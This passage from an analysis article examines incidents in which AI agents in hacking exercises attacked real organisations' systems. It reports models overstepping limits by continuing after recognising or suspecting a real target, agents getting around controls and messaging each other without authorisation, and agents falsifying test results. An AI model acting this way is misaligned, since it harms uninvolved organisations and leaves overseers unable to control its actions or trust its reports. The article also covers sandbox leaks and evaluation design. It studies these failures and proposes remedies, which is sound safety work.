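| Claude Opus 4.7 | Recognised in all four of its runs that the system was real, but continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Suspected that it was on the real internet, then decided that it was in a simulation and continued |
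| An internal research model | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

In two of its four runs, Opus 4.7 reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Mythos 5 wrote that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then took the 2026 date on the systems as proof that somebody had staged them. Its actions affected 15 real systems.

Invented numbers can show how a model should weigh such evidence. Suppose the prompt leaves it 95% confident that it is in a simulation, which is odds of 19 to 1. It then finds something that is 20 times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. The odds of a simulation fall to 19 to 20, so the target is slightly more likely to be real than not. The date should have made little difference, because a real system would have shown it too. Mythos 5 probably found the date suspicious because most of its training text came from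 earlier years. The time that had passed since training was a source of error here, whereas the date played no part in the X-ray classifier's success.

Even a small chance that a target is real can also be reason enough for a model to stop. If attacking a real organisation is 1,000 times as bad as capturing the flag is good, the attack is worth the risk only when the chance that the target is real is below about 0.1%. By that calculation, even the 5% chance at the start was far too high.

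Such a strict threshold causes problems because good tests look realistic. Anthropic points out that a realistic target isn't clear evidence that a model has left the simulation. A model that stopped at the slightest doubt would fail many realistic tests, and its developers would underestimate what it could do. Listing the systems in scope would be better than making the model guess.

### Separate verdicts on Anthropic's models

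The internal research model met unsuitable conditions and mostly responded well, although Anthropic says the model went further than it should have before stopping. Opus 4.7's behaviour is harder to excuse because, once it had recognised that the system was real, the false statement in the prompt no longer explained its mistake. If Anthropic intended its models to leave real organisations alone, Opus 4.7 failed to meet that standard.

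Mythos 5 lies between them because it continued to act on a false belief, but only after it had considered the truth and rejected it on poor evidence, when a mistake could do serious harm. Anthropic also says that the lengths the model went to fell short of ideal behaviour, whatever it believed. Judged by intention, both the model and the test failed.

After the incidents, Anthropic said it most wants models to recognise a real target and stop without being asked. That statement is enough to guide repairs, but blame depends on what Anthropic had said or accepted beforehand. Mythos 5 had written that the plan was surely not the intended solution, which suggests earlier training had taught it something about the limit.

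The comparison between models is weak evidence of progress because the models faced different scenarios, and Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from it. Six runs out of 141,006 also isn't a useful failure rate, because Anthropic's July post doesn't report how many runs brought a model into contact with a real system.

By the standard of use, the testers had a legitimate purpose but an unsafe plan. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had properly checked that the machines were offline, and monitoring the logs in real time could have exposed the problem sooner. The affected organisations had not agreed to take part. But Anthropic says neither it nor Irregular knew about the open connection until July. Some OpenAI staff had seen their agents get around the controls weeks before the attack, so OpenAI had more reason to stop its tests.

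The obvious remedy for unsuitable conditions is to close the internet connection and tell the models the truth about their environment and the limits of the task. Anthropic thinks Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if it had been told clearly which systems were in scope. But these measures wouldn't correct what Opus 4.7 did after recognising a real system. To correct that, developers need sealed exercises in which a model can reach some simulated systems that it must leave alone. These exercises would reward the two policies differently, as the levels with a moved coin do.

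### What the missing training records would settle

Only the companies can say with any confidence what their training rewarded. OpenAI has disclosed that training reinforced out-of-bounds probing, but has not published how often probing earned a reward compared with honest work or stopping. The origin of the behaviour in training was outside the scope that OpenAI agreed with Wijk and colleagues, and OpenAI removed some details about how it had trained the research model from their report. Anthropic has not published the rewards behind its models' behaviour in these tests either. The answers to a few questions could change the verdicts and the remedies:

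| Question | If it did | If it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Did OpenAI's training often reward going outside the task? | The agents did what training favoured, so the rewards need to change | The behaviour came from something else, perhaps general persistence, which OpenAI needs to identify |
| Did OpenAI's training reward unauthorised communication? | The message board was a normal condition, and OpenAI should stop rewarding its use | A habit of teamwork met unsuitable conditions, and models need to learn whom to trust |
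| Did Anthropic's training reward models for leaving reachable systems alone when they were out of scope? | The models had some training in the limit but failed to apply it, so Anthropic should study how they judge whether a target is real | Training gave them little reason to learn the limit, so Anthropic should add exercises that teach it |

Records of what the agents did also have limits. Wijk and colleagues examined roughly 1,300 transcripts and found that at least 96 contained results that agents had falsified, although the ones they found were small and obvious tests. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, even though copies of that model had joined the attack, and they warn that it sometimes adopted the agents' point of view too readily.

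The Decoder reports that, after the Hugging Face attack, METR called for investigations into the motives behind serious misbehaviour and into how training and deployment produced them. Access is beginning to improve. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that Anthropic will give six METR employees access similar to its own risk team's, excluding user data, legal information and details of model architecture. METR can publish its analysis, though Anthropic may ask it to black out information in predefined categories. Punto Informatico does not list reward records among the exclusions, so METR may be able to examine them.

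Without those records, investigators can still learn something by experiment if they have access to the model. Wijk and colleagues could not query OpenAI's research model because the company had deactivated it and closed it even to its own researchers. Anthropic could build a sealed copy of one of its tests, add a simulated company that is out of scope, and vary only the prompt's statement about internet access. Suppose a model attacks that company in 60% of runs when told it has no internet access and in 5% when told it does. The false statement would then explain most of the attacks, and correcting the prompt would be the first remedy. If the model still attacked in 55% of runs when told it had access, correcting the prompt would achieve little, and Anthropic would need to retrain the model.
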